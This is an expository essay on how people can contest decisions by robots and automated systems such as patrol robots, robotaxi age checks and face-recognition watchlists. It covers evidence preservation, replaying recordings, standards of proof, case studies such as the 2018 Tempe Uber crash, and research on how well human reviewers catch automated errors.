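US criminal defence lawyers have more experience than most people of challenging software when someone else holds the records. Jin and Salehi (2024), in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, interviewed 17 people who worked in or with public defence, which represents defendants who cannot afford a lawyer. The interviews covered tools such as face recognition, gunshot detection and DNA software. The study is small and includes no police, prosecutors or software companies, so it can't show how often defence lawyers face the obstacles it describes.

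Some interviewees said police hid their use of face recognition. In one typical sequence, software suggests a suspect, police show his photograph to a witness, and the witness picks him out. Prosecutors then present only the witness's identification, so the defence cannot challenge the software at an admissibility hearing. A guard who stops someone because of a robot's alert could similarly report that he "saw a trespasser", without mentioning the robot.

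Other records never existed. One defender said that officers had to keep only a screenshot of the first eight results from a face search that returned about 200. When records did exist, companies often called them trade secrets or released them only under strict confidentiality agreements. One interviewee said that a company's agreement, read literally, would have barred an expert from telling the court about a fault without the company's consent. Some records arrived just before trial, and some defendants waited in jail in the meantime.

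When defense lawyers came close to examining the software, prosecutors or companies sometimes withdrew the evidence, or prosecutors offered a better plea deal. The defendant benefited, but the lawyers learned nothing they could use for the next client. A robotaxi company could do much the same by restoring an account as soon as the rider asks for the score behind the age check. The rider should accept the restored account, but the company should still finish the review, because the same fault may be locking out other people.

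### Good reasons to withhold a record

Operators have legitimate reasons to limit what they release. Cabin video may show other passengers. Details of a patrol robot's route and blind spots would help a burglar, and releasing a maker's software could let competitors copy it.

These are reasons to limit what outsiders see, but the operator's own reviewer can see the complete file without exposing it to burglars or competitors. The affected person can have a redacted version, with bystanders' faces blurred and sensitive settings removed. The operator should mark and explain each redaction so that the person can object to it. It should also list every record it holds or has deleted, because people can't object to a missing record if they don't know it existed.

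Trade secrets need not prevent an authority from explaining a decision. In *Case 2*, Zußner and Wang (2026) discuss an imaginary Ms Tramp, who applies for a licence to run a newspaper kiosk. An authority refuses her because of an AI program's negative opinion, and won't let her see the program. Zußner writes that in Austria the authority must explain the factors behind the refusal, but can do so without giving her the source code. Wang writes that a Chinese court would weigh a company's trade secrets against the public interest in disclosure. But Wang argues that the factors used and a general explanation of the code should not count as secret, because otherwise the authority could issue licences from "a complete and impenetrable black box".

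Public authorities have these duties, but most private robot operators do not. The distinction between code and reasons is still useful, because a reviewer deciding whether a man was trespassing would rarely need the source code.

In Ms Tramp's case, Austrian, Chinese and EU law would probably all prevent the authority from defending its unexplained refusal with reasons it gave only after she went to court. An operator with hours of video could easily find a new reason too. But once a rider has proved his age, the operator should withdraw the age flag, whatever else the video shows.

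### Inspection by a neutral expert

If the affected person does not trust the operator's search, a neutral expert can examine the original records and report to both sides without revealing the secrets in them. Before anyone switches the robot on, the expert should copy its memory and then work from the copy. Tesla's own methods failed to find the snapshot, so the expert should be free to use other tools. Any confidentiality agreement should forbid publishing the code but explicitly allow the expert to tell the reviewer and the affected person about faults.

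In the Benavides case, the expert who found the data worked for the plaintiffs. Hiring one neutral expert is cheaper than hiring one for each side, but a neutral expert may look less hard than one with a reason to find fault. Even one expert costs too much for most disputes over a refused ride. An inspection makes more sense when a worker has lost her job or when many people complain about the same software.

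### If the record is gone

A court can sometimes let a jury assume that a missing record would have harmed the case of the party that failed to keep it. Lawyers call this an adverse inference. In *Incardone v. Royal Caribbean Cruises Ltd* (2019), the plaintiffs asked the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida for one because the cruise line had overwritten security video.

US federal courts generally reserve this remedy for deliberate losses. In *Meta Platforms v. BrandTotal* (2022), as summarised by the law firm Sidley, the judge found the defendant at least negligent in failing to preserve evidence. He let the jury draw an adverse inference only if it found the failure intentional. He also ordered the defendant to pay 75% of what the other side had spent on the motion about the lost evidence. The Benavides plaintiffs wanted default judgment, a still harsher penalty, for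 which Judge Bloom required bad faith, harm to the other side's case, and proof that a lighter penalty would not be enough.

Courts are cautious because these penalties can decide a whole lawsuit. An operator's own review can use a simpler rule, because withdrawing an accusation does not punish anyone. The operator made the accusation and chose how long to keep the evidence. If it can't support the accusation with a recording or other reliable evidence, it should withdraw the accusation, even if it lost the record by accident.

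The date of the request also matters. Suppose a site overwrites its robot's video after 30 days. If a man disputes a trespass flag on day 5 and the site still lets the video disappear, the reviewer should assume that the video would have supported him. If he first complains on day 45, the site will already have overwritten the video on its normal schedule, so the reviewer should decide on whatever evidence remains. A detailed note from a guard who spoke to him might be enough to uphold the flag, but a log entry reading "trespasser detected" would not be.

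The reviewer should also consider why the man waited. If nobody told him about the flag until day 40, he could not have asked for the video in time, and the site should bear the consequences. Otherwise, an operator could avoid challenges by keeping its flags secret until the evidence was gone.

This rule will sometimes clear someone who did what the robot recorded. That does little harm when the man was only sitting on a wall, but it could be serious if a robotaxi detected a real rifle and the company then lost the video. In that case, the company could restore the rider's account but have an agent check the cabin camera at the start of the next few trips. It should tell the rider why and set a date for the checks to end.

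## Deciding a case step by step

A reviewer who has the evidence file, or what survives of it, can sensibly start by establishing what the robot decided and under which rule. The next steps are to look at the raw recording before the robot's label, check the software version and the sensors, hear the person, and replay the recording if that would help. The reviewer then weighs everything together, decides, gives reasons and arranges for the operator to repair any harm. Many cases can end early. For example, an adult rider whom an age check mistook for a child may only have to show a passport. The ICO says that a procedure for contesting decisions "doesn't have to be complicated".

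### What the robot decided, and under which rule

The reviewer should start by writing down the decision and the rule behind it in one sentence, such as "At 21:14 on 3 June, the robot told a man to leave the north courtyard because it closes to visitors at 9 pm." A single complaint often covers several decisions. If the robot also reported the man to the police and the site put him on a list of banned people, the reviewer has three decisions to consider and might uphold the first but cancel the other two. The investigators in the exoskeleton exercise run by Winfield and colleagues likewise realised they had two accidents to explain.

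Some rules are too vague to check. Aler Tubella and colleagues suggest that an organisation's lawyers and engineers translate such rules into precise conditions before anyone complains. In their airline example, "comparable to previous years' prices" means within 30% of the average for the same fare tier, route and day over the past five years. A site could similarly replace its ban on "loitering" with a ban on staying in the courtyard for more than 15 minutes after 9 pm without permission.

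They expect their method to work best for clear rules that depend little on the outside world, but rules about people often depend on it heavily. For example, the robot's log can show that the man stayed for 20 minutes, but someone may have to ask a guard whether he had permission.

If the operator cannot identify the rule, the reviewer should cancel the decision, because there is nothing to judge it against. If the robot applied the rule correctly but the rule seems unfair, the reviewer should tell whoever wrote it.

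### The recording before the label

A colleague can prepare a copy of the video without the robot's labels or scores, so that they don't influence the reviewer. The reviewer watches it, notes what is visible ("man with a hose, beside the flower bed for four minutes"), and only then compares these notes with the robot's log.

Labels can mislead, as a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows. In March 2018, an Uber test car hit a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software first labelled her a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object", and finally alternated between "bicycle" and "unknown object". Anyone who saw only the last label, "bicycle", would have thought the car had hit a cyclist. The software never labelled her a pedestrian, because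 its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It also discarded her earlier positions each time the label changed, so it couldn't correctly predict where she was going.

Raw video can also mislead. In the car's recordings, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. But investigators who visited the road at the same time of night could see much better than the camera had. In a police test, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague, standing in for the woman, from 637 feet away. If a man says he could not read a courtyard's closing times in the dark, the reviewer should visit after dark instead of relying on the robot's camera.

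The reviewer needs to make the same comparison for sound. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) recommends that a robot that listens to people ideally record both the raw audio and the text its speech recogniser produced. If a visitor said "I work here" and the recogniser transcribed it as "I walk here", the reviewer could find the mistake by listening to the audio.

### Version, settings and sensor health

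The reviewer next checks that the software version, threshold, map and calibration in the file were the ones in use at the time. Where possible, they should compare the robot's measurements with another source. In Tempe, the car's original Volvo equipment had recorded much of the same data as Uber's system, and the NTSB confirmed that the two records were consistent. The operator of a patrol robot could compare the robot's log with a door record or footage from a fixed camera.

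A fault matters only if it could have affected the decision. If the rear camera wasn't working but the man was standing in front of the robot, the reviewer can note the fault and continue. If the front camera had slipped out of position, the reviewer should set aside any measurement that relied on it and decide the case on the remaining evidence.

A robot can make the wrong decision even when its sensors are working. Uber's system reported no sensor or system failures on the trip that ended in the crash.

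### Hearing the person

Under the ICO's draft guidance, people must have a chance to supply information that the organisation may have missed. They can do this better if they know what the organisation has, so the reviewer should send them the clip and the rule in advance. The reviewer can start with an open question such as "What were you doing there?", then ask specific ones about permission, signs and anyone who could confirm the person's account. The reviewer should then contact those people. In Bristol, the investigators interviewed the two workers, as well as a supervisor, the senior manager, the paramedic and the manufacturer's representative, before examining the log.

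Hearing someone is pointless if no evidence they give can change the outcome. South West Londoner reports that London police held Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes after face-matching software wrongly flagged him. They demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he had shown them several identity documents. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* states that trained officers review every alert before acting, and that none of the force's 12 false alerts in the previous year led to an arrest, but a count of arrests would not include a stop like Thompson's.

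Before the conversation, the reviewer should write down what evidence would be enough to cancel the decision. If a passport would not be enough, the person needs to know what would.

### What a replay shows

In a replay, an engineer should run the recorded sensor data through the version of the robot's software that made the decision and check whether it produces the same labels and scores at the same moments. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) gives a strict version of this test for software agents. If the replay starts from the same saved state and receives the same events, its final state should have the same hash as the original final state.

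A match is good evidence that the file contains the data and software behind the decision, but no evidence that the decision was right. If an age check mistook a man with dwarfism for a child, the same software version will probably repeat the mistake whenever it receives the same video. An operator that tells him "We re-ran the footage and the system confirmed the result" has tested its record-keeping but has not reviewed his case. The ICO also expects a human to assess any reconsidered decision before the organisation applies it.

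The engineer should compare the steps as well as the result. *DNative-Twin* (2026) describes two runs that both approve a purchase, although one skipped a required review. Similarly, a patrol robot's replay might produce the original trespass flag without checking the list of people allowed on the site. Comparing only the flags would miss this difference, which could matter to the man.

A mismatch does not prove that anyone tampered with the file. Robots often run several programs at once. *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains that the order in which these programs read the same sensor data can affect what happens. An older paper, *Execution replay and debugging*, notes that some inputs must arrive during a replay at exactly the same moment as in the original run.

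Sagmeister, Weinmann and colleagues (2026), in *RSLCPP*, measured how much replays can vary. They ran a program that estimates a vehicle's position from lidar 100 times on each of several processors, using the same recorded drive each time. The programs communicated through ROS 2, a widely used framework for robot software. One processor gave the same position error every time, but on two others the error varied considerably, and a fourth was too slow for the program to work. When the researchers used their own tool to run everything in a fixed order, every run on every processor gave the same result.

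A reviewer should therefore ask for many replays on the same type of computer that the robot uses. If the flag appears in only 60 out of 100 replays, the original decision may have depended partly on timing, which is a reason to give it less weight. A fixed-order replay is easier to repeat, but it may process the data in a different order than the robot did that night.

### Changing one input

An engineer can also change one input and rerun the replay to see whether that input affected the decision. If a patrol robot flagged a man at 21:14 and the flag disappears when the engineer sets the clock to 20:50, the closing time made the difference. If the engineer removes the hose from the video and the flag stays, the hose probably didn't affect the result. According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), what-if questions are a standard part of holding someone accountable, and an expert usually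 chooses them. After a traffic accident, for example, the expert might ask what would have happened if the car had been going slower or the pedestrian had been visible earlier.

Changing only one input can hide a cause. Suppose the robot flags anyone in the courtyard after 9 pm and anyone sitting on the wall at any time. A man sitting on the wall at 21:14 breaks both rules. If the engineer changes only the time, the robot still flags him because he is on the wall, and if the engineer only moves him off the wall, it still flags him because he is in the courtyard after 9 pm. Each test wrongly suggests that the changed input was irrelevant, so the engineer also has to change both together. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* warns that a run with one change does not by itself prove a cause, and recommends repeating runs and considering other possible explanations.

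A replay also cannot show how people would have reacted if the robot had behaved differently. If the man left because the robot shouted at him, he will still leave in the replay after the engineer replaces the shout with a polite question.

Some developers explore such alternatives with "driving world models", AI systems that generate video of what might happen next. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, tested two of these models on 186 simulated cases. The researchers could rerun each scene in the simulator with the car driving differently, so they knew what would have happened. The usual method gives a model the start of the recording and the car's new path, but not what happened next. With this method, the models often left out real events, such as another car emerging from a side street. They averaged 0.38 and 0.31 on a scale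 from 0 (the event is missing) to 1 (the video reproduces it). When the researchers also supplied evidence from the later footage, the scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67.

Those tests covered only about a second after the change, under the assumption that nobody else reacted to it. So a generated video can illustrate a theory about an incident, but a reviewer should not treat it as a record of what happened.

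The result also depends on who chooses the comparison. In January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who had run out from behind an SUV. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact, and the company used a model to estimate that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The Robot Report noted that this was difficult to verify because Waymo had not released a video.

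Waymo compares its car with a human driver "in this same situation", which seems to mean one already driving at the same speed. But a careful human might have been driving more slowly. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts, based partly on a school's camera. The crash happened at about 8.30 am in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone, and five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. Waymo's figure may be correct, but it doesn't show whether 17 mph was too fast there.

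In the Tempe case, Volvo simulated how the car's standard emergency braking, which was off while Uber's system was driving, would have responded to 20 variations in the woman's walking speed and direction. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but testing a range of variations at least showed how much the result depended on her movements. The affected person should also be able to propose a what-if question. For example, a worker might ask whether the robot would have flagged her if a pallet had not been blocking the walkway.

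### Weighing a face match at the gate

Face matching shows why a reviewer has to know how often a robot encounters what it looks for. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a robot at a site's entrance compares 2,000 visitors a day with a list of banned people and refuses entry to anyone who matches. Its false positive rate is 0.05%, so it wrongly flags about one visitor a day. Banned people arrive once every two days on average, and the robot detects 90% of them, so it correctly flags an average of 0.45 people a day.

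The robot therefore raises 1.45 flags a day, of which 0.45, or about 31%, are right. A flagged visitor is probably not on the list, but a reviewer might think he almost certainly is if the operator advertises, truthfully, that the robot wrongly flags only one innocent visitor in 2,000.

The reviewer can then add the evidence about this visitor. Perhaps he shows a work pass with a name that is not on the list. If half of innocent visitors could produce such a pass, but only 5% of banned people could (by borrowing or forging one), the pass is ten times more likely if he is innocent. The reviewer divides the 0.45 by ten and leaves the 1 as it is. For evidence that is ten times more likely if he is on the list, such as a distinctive tattoo, the reviewer would multiply the 0.45 by ten instead.

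| Evidence | True flags for each false one | Chance that the flag is right |
|---|---|---|
| The flag alone | 0.45 | 31% |
| Flag, plus evidence ten times likelier if he is innocent | 0.045 | 4% |
| Flag, plus evidence ten times likelier if he is on the list | 4.5 | 82% |

Each piece of evidence has to add something new. A second match from the next video frame adds little, because whatever confused the software in the first frame probably confused it in the second. The reviewer will rarely know the exact numbers, but even rough estimates can keep them from treating a low false positive rate as near-certainty.

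Police trials with fixed cameras in London show the same effect. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that the British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces and got one alert, which was false, giving a false alert rate of about 0.0003% of faces. The Metropolitan Police had the same rate across more than three million faces, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, but nearly all of its alerts were correct. South West Londoner reports that 0.56% of its alerts were false in 2025. This may be partly because more wanted people walked past the Metropolitan Police's cameras, but one alert at the stations is too few to be sure.

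A reviewer needs figures from the site where the decision was made. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists the watchlist size, threshold, true and false alerts and estimated number of faces for each deployment of live facial recognition. In Ilford on 6 January, for example, the cameras captured an estimated 18,285 faces and the system raised 12 alerts, all of which police recorded as true. Robot operators could keep the same records.

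The site's overall false positive rate can still be wrong for a particular visitor. If the robot's software makes more mistakes with people who look like him, the overall rate will make the flag against him seem stronger than it is. The BBC reports that eight out of ten of the Metropolitan Police's false alerts were for Black people, although the force said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

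Even a very reliable system does not justify upholding a flag without looking at the case. A reviewer who upholds every flag because 99% of the robot's flags are right will also uphold every false one. People who ask for a review are also probably more likely to be innocent than others the robot has flagged, since a banned person has less reason to invite a closer look.

### How sure the reviewer should be

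Civil courts in many countries decide whether a claim is more likely true than not, while criminal courts require much stronger proof. According to *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021), guidance on the EU's GDPR suggests the right to contest a decision requires an internal review, but does not explain how to do one. The operator should therefore choose a standard of proof and publish it before any case arises.

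"More likely than not" is a reasonable minimum standard for keeping a ban or a mark on someone's record, and the operator should have to meet it. The flag at the gate, at 31%, would not meet that standard even if the visitor had no work pass.

The standard for keeping a mark should rise with the harm a false one would do. Let H be the harm of keeping a false mark, L the harm of deleting a true one, and p the probability that the mark is true. Keeping the mark does less expected harm than deleting it only if (1 − p) × H is less than p × L, which means p must be greater than H ÷ (H + L). If the two harms are equal, p must be above 50%. If a false mark would get a worker fired, and the reviewer considers this three times as harmful as deleting a true one, p must be above 75%.

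Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but the formula shows why a flag might justify asking a visitor for identification without justifying a permanent ban, and why a robot should sometimes act on a small risk. If an unnecessary stop does one-hundredth as much harm as hitting someone, the robot should stop whenever the risk of hitting them is above about 1%.

### A worker at the edge of the safety zone

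In another invented case, a warehouse robot stops and records that a worker was 0.2 metres inside its safety zone. The robot's position measurements can be wrong by up to 0.3 metres in either direction, so she may have been anywhere from 0.5 metres inside the zone to 0.1 metres outside it, and nobody can tell from the record whether she was inside.

If the worker was equally likely to be anywhere in this range, there is an 83% chance that she was in the zone, because five-sixths of the range lies inside it. But if a walkway runs along the edge of the zone, workers may spend ten times as long in the last 10 centimetres outside the line as in any 10 centimetres inside it. The strip outside then counts for ten and the five strips inside count for one each, so the chance that she was inside is 5 in 15, or 33%.

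The reviewer probably doesn't know how long workers spend in each strip, and shouldn't base the decision on either percentage. Ceiling camera footage or a colleague's account might settle the matter. The reviewer should also check whether the line painted on the floor matches the zone on the robot's map, because the worker could see only the paint.

The robot's caution was reasonable at the time because the worker was close to a moving machine, the robot could not locate her exactly, and stopping delayed work by only a few seconds. Whether the mark against her should stand is a separate question. It should not stand unless other evidence shows that she was inside the zone, because a mark could contribute to a warning or dismissal.

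The operator should record the two answers separately. If it logs the case only as a "false flag", its engineers may conclude that the robot stopped unnecessarily and make it less cautious. Uber's designers, worried about false alarms, programmed the test car to hold back emergency braking for one second after detecting a danger. In Tempe, that second began 1.2 seconds before the car hit the woman. The warehouse can delete the worker's name and still keep a record that the robot stopped in that aisle, which may help reveal that the walkway is too close to the zone.

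If the robot had recorded her 0.8 metres inside, she would have been in the zone even after allowing for the error. The reviewer would then have to ask why she was there, because a worker who stepped around a pallet that blocked the only walkway may not deserve a mark either.

### The decision and the reasons

The reviewer can uphold the decision, cancel it, or uphold only part of it. If the evidence does not meet the standard, the reviewer should cancel the decision instead of leaving it on file as "unresolved". A second person should check any decision to uphold a serious accusation, since reviewers make mistakes too. Neither person should have taken part in the original decision.

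The reasons should cover the facts, the rule, the evidence and the person's own arguments. The ICO recommends a system that keeps an audit trail of the main points in a decision. If the system considered alternatives, the organisation should understand why the system did not choose them. A letter to the man with the hose could read: "We have cancelled the report that you trespassed in the north courtyard on 3 June. The video shows you watering the plants, and the site manager has confirmed that volunteers may stay until 10 pm. The robot did not have the list of volunteers. We have told the police that our report was wrong and enclose a copy of our message."

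Advice on avoiding another flag does not replace a decision. Lyons and colleagues describe a distinction between an appeal, which can correct a wrong decision, and a narrow kind of "recourse", which assumes the decision was right and tells the person what to change. If an agent only advises an adult rider to sit where the camera can see his face more clearly, the rider still doesn't know whether the company accepts that he is an adult.

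### Repairing the harm

When the operator restores access, it should confirm that the update has reached every robot before it tells the person to come back. A robot that was charging or offline at the time may still hold the old list.

Watchlists need particular care because several organisations may have copies. The operator should delete the entry from the original list first, or the next routine update could restore it. It should then ask the software supplier, other sites and anyone else who received the entry to delete it, and get confirmation from each. If the operator keeps a copy of the case file, it should store it where the robots cannot search it.

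Police and employers who received a false report need a correction as clear as the original accusation. "We have no further concerns" could mean that the man did trespass but the site has forgiven him. The correction should state that the report was wrong and give its date and reference number, so that the recipient can find and amend its own record. An employer should also reverse anything it did because of the flag, such as issuing a warning, withholding a bonus or giving a poor appraisal.

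Compensation should reflect what the person lost. SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026) reports that a B&M store in Cardiff wrongly put Byron Long on a watchlist and accused him of stealing goods worth £75. The shop's CCTV confirmed that he had bought a £7 packet of cat treats. B&M apologised and offered him a £25 voucher, which he refused. A voucher is a poor remedy for someone who may never want to enter the shop again. A robot's operator could instead pay for another taxi, lost wages or the cost of obtaining evidence, and add something for distress or public embarrassment.

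If the software caused the mistake, the operator should also fix it for everyone else. Cruise recalled its software after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in an October 2023 crash. According to the recall report published by NHTSA, the car's response depended on how it classified a collision, and it could try to pull over when it should have stayed still. One well-documented case revealed a fault that could affect other cars.

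An engineer can test a repair by replaying the disputed recording on the new version. Uber did this with the sensor data from the Tempe crash, and reported that its newer software would have recognised the pedestrian and begun to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact. But software that has been adjusted to handle one recording correctly can still be unreliable on others, so engineers should also test it on other recordings, including some in which the robot was right to raise a flag.

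The repair may not involve software. Two of the four recommendations from the exoskeleton investigation were technical, including an alarm for failed muscle sensors. The other two were workplace rules, such as keeping co-workers a safe distance from anyone wearing the device. In the warehouse, moving the pallet out of the walkway might prevent more flags than any update to the robot.

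## How well human reviewers catch a machine's mistakes

A careful procedure helps only if the reviewer notices when the robot was wrong. Researchers have little evidence on how well people do this with robots, but they have often tested people who check other software. Those reviewers miss many of the software's mistakes and add some of their own.

Most of this research is about people who check a machine's output before anyone acts on it. A reviewer who hears an appeal has an advantage, because the affected person can supply new evidence, such as a passport.

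### Three ways a human check can fail

In October 2025, gun-detection software at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun. Security staff checked the image and cancelled the alert within about two minutes. The principal, apparently unaware of this, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for support. Armed police then came and handcuffed the boy.

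The staff had caught the mistake quickly, but their correction did not reach everyone who could act on the alert. The same could happen with a patrol robot that alerts both a guard and a site manager. If the guard dismisses the alert on his own screen, the manager may still call the police. A cancellation should go automatically to everyone who received the alert, and the operator should confirm that it arrived.

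Tech Times UK's *Terminal Cancer Patient Wrongly Banned From Sainsbury's Over Facial Recognition Blunder* (2026) reports that at a Sainsbury's in Bromley on 7 November 2026, an employee mistook Monia Indge for someone Facewatch's facial recognition software had flagged. Guards escorted her out without saying what she had supposedly done. Sainsbury's apologised ten days later and acknowledged human error. Oleh Sinkevych, whom staff had wrongly told to leave another branch on 24 October, said the software was leading staff to "switch off their own judgement".

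Facewatch says that its system flagged the right people in both cases and that the human check failed. If so, the people meant to catch the software's mistakes introduced new ones. Retail Gazette's *Facial recognition* reports that, after Warren Rajah's removal in January, Sainsbury's said no store manager had wrongly approached a shopper before. Counting Matt Arnold's removal in August, Indge's was at least the fourth such case of the year. Nobody can calculate an error rate from four cases, but a guard who receives a patrol robot's alert on his phone could easily approach the wrong person too.

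In the Netherlands, software scans photographs for drivers holding phones, and a person is supposed to check each photograph before a fine goes out. Tim Hansen was fined in 2023 although, by his account, he was only scratching his head. If he is right, the software mistook his empty hand for one holding a phone, and the reviewer missed the error. One case can't show how often this happens. Most of the research concerns failures like this one, in which a person reviews the software's mistake and accepts it.

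### What the laws assume

Many laws rely on people to catch a machine's mistakes. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green concludes that the evidence supports none of these approaches, because most studies find that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask.

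One reason is automation bias, which leads to two kinds of error. People may fail to act because the machine raised no alert, as when a guard ignores a man climbing a fence because the patrol robot did not react to him. They may also follow a wrong alert despite evidence against it, as when the guard removes a man who is plainly watering the plants. Reviewers of appeals mainly risk the second error, since nobody appeals against an alert the robot never raised. Green cites research on police in London, who judged live face matches correct about three times as often as they were.

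US judges regularly overrule programs that estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial, often to detain people whom the program recommended releasing. Studies have found that judges treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. A reviewer who often disagrees with the machine is therefore not necessarily a good one.

Green is also sceptical of the right to request human review after a decision. It leaves the work of challenging the decision to people already harmed by it, many of whom will not know about the right or have the means to use it. He also expects the reviewer will usually be no better at judging the machine's output than someone who checked it earlier. This second objection is weaker when the affected person brings new evidence, because participants in most of the studies he cites only had to decide whether to trust a prediction.

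Some of the evidence is more encouraging. Green himself mentions a child welfare office in Pennsylvania where staff overrode many of a program's errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a system in Michigan that accused people of unemployment benefit fraud. An audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong when no human took part, compared with 44% when someone had reviewed the case. The reviewers seem to have helped a great deal, although 44% is still a high error rate and the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

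### What the human is there to do

Crootof and her co-authors argue that lawmakers often add a human to an automated process without deciding what that person is for. They list nine possible roles, including correcting errors, giving reasons, slowing the process down, taking responsibility, and linking the system to its users.

Helping customers and catching a machine's errors require different people and different conditions. A robotaxi company might hire support agents because they are good at calming upset riders, and also count them as its check on the software that estimates riders' ages. An agent with four minutes per call and no access to the video can calm riders well but can hardly check the software. The operator should write down which errors it expects each person to catch, and then test whether that person catches them.

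Sometimes the human mainly takes the blame. Crootof and colleagues call a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crushes in a crash to protect the driver. Their example is the USS John McCain, a US Navy destroyer that collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. The type on its navigation system showing which station was steering was so small that neither helmsman noticed the wrong one had control. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

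"Human error" may accurately describe what happened to Indge, but it doesn't explain why staff in several shops made similar mistakes. They may have had too little training, a poor image on a small screen, or no instruction to compare the shopper with the picture again before speaking to her. Facewatch accepted that it shares responsibility for making the check work. If guards keep approaching the wrong people, the operator should change the alert as well as correct the guards.

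### Comparing two faces

If a robot refuses someone entry because of a face match, the reviewer may have to decide whether two photographs of unfamiliar faces show the same person. *Matching Faces Against the Clock* puts the usual error rate for this task at 10% to 20%, even with high-quality photographs taken on the same day.

Professionals are not necessarily better at matching faces. White, Kemp and colleagues tested 30 passport officers at their desks in Sydney for *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014). Students walked up to each desk, and the officer had ten seconds to decide whether the photograph on a laptop showed that student. The officers rejected 6% of the genuine photographs and accepted 14% of the false ones. The conditions were easier than in real life, because the genuine photographs were only a few days old and the false ones came from a small, varied group of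 students.

Officers with long experience did no better than recent recruits. In a second test, 27 officers took much longer than a group of students to compare pairs of photographs, but they were not significantly more accurate overall. Some individuals made no mistakes, while others scored below 70% on tasks where guessing would give 50%.

The task gets harder when software chooses the faces, because it picks out people who look alike. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) used Australian passport photographs. For each applicant, a program searched more than a million images and displayed eight similar faces. Participants had to find an older photograph of the applicant among them or say that none was there. Students gave the right answer for 45% of adults and 39% of children. Half of the displays did not include the applicant,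 so someone who always answered "absent" would have scored about 50%.

Passport officers who used this kind of system at work did no better than untrained people. A group of specialist examiners scored 20 percentage points higher, but there were only seven of them. Their employer had also both selected and trained them, so the result doesn't show whether selection or training made the difference.

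A support agent should therefore not settle a disputed face match by eye alone. Evidence that does not depend on the face, such as proof that the visitor was abroad on the day of the original theft, is much safer.

### When the reviewer sees the machine's answer

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, tested whether people can ignore a machine's answer. Thirty students looked at 210 pairs of faces, each labelled "same", "different" or "unresolved". Of the labels, 60% were right, 20% were wrong and 20% read "unresolved". The researchers warned the students that some labels were wrong and told them to ignore every label.

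The labels influenced the students anyway. When two photographs showed the same person, the students were right 81% of the time with a correct label, 76% with an unresolved one and 72% with a wrong one. When the photographs showed different people, the figures were 69%, 63% and 61%.

When a robot wrongly matches a visitor to a banned person, the reviewer is in a similar position to a student shown two different faces labelled "same". The wrong label influenced the students, but they still recognised 61% of these pairs as different. They got only 63% right without a label, so much of the problem was the difficulty of the task itself. Each student saw only three of these mislabelled pairs, so the exact 61% figure is uncertain.

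A human colleague's answer can have the same effect. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) showed 376 volunteers an earlier decision about pairs of faces, then asked them to rate how similar the faces were. The decision shifted the ratings whether the researchers attributed it to a computer or to a person. So if an officer has already confirmed a robot's flag, the reviewer should not see the officer's verdict at first either.

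The software's influence on reviewers seems to grow when the image is poor. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* that people relied more on the software's decision when the faces were masked. A patrol robot's video of a man in a hood at night might have a similar effect. The reviewer would then rely on the software most when it is also likely to be less accurate.

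Hiding the software's answer altogether deprives reviewers of useful help, though. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* notes that modern systems are often much better at matching faces than the average person, and can help people notice rare mismatched pairs. Ideally, reviewers would correct the software's errors and accept its answer when their own is wrong. In the few studies of people and software working together on such pairs, the teams have fallen well short of this.

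### Which remedies work

Some evidence supports asking reviewers to look at the raw recording before they see the robot's label. Green cites studies in which people made better use of a program's advice when they had to make a preliminary decision first.

But a reviewer of an appeal already knows that the robot flagged the person. An operator can partly solve this by mixing the disputed clip with clips of people whom no robot flagged, and asking the same question about each, such as "Is this person inside the painted line?" The reviewer can't tell which clip is under appeal until they have answered the question for every clip. This works for questions that video can settle, but not for whether someone had permission to be there.

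Reviewers also need enough time. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that people in a hurry rely more on the software. Extra time does not guarantee accuracy, as the slow passport officers in Sydney showed. Breaks may not help much either. In *Face matching in a long task*, neither enforced rest nor moving between desks kept people accurate. Time is probably most useful when the reviewer uses it to find other evidence, such as by calling a witness, instead of looking longer at the same image.

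Training has had mixed results. Nearly all of the Sydney officers had learned to compare faces feature by feature, but this did not seem to help. Green says training can reduce automation bias but does not eliminate it. Training that tells people after each attempt whether they were right looks more promising, though White and colleagues describe the gains as modest. They expect a larger benefit from choosing people who are already good at the task, because individual differences are large and stable.

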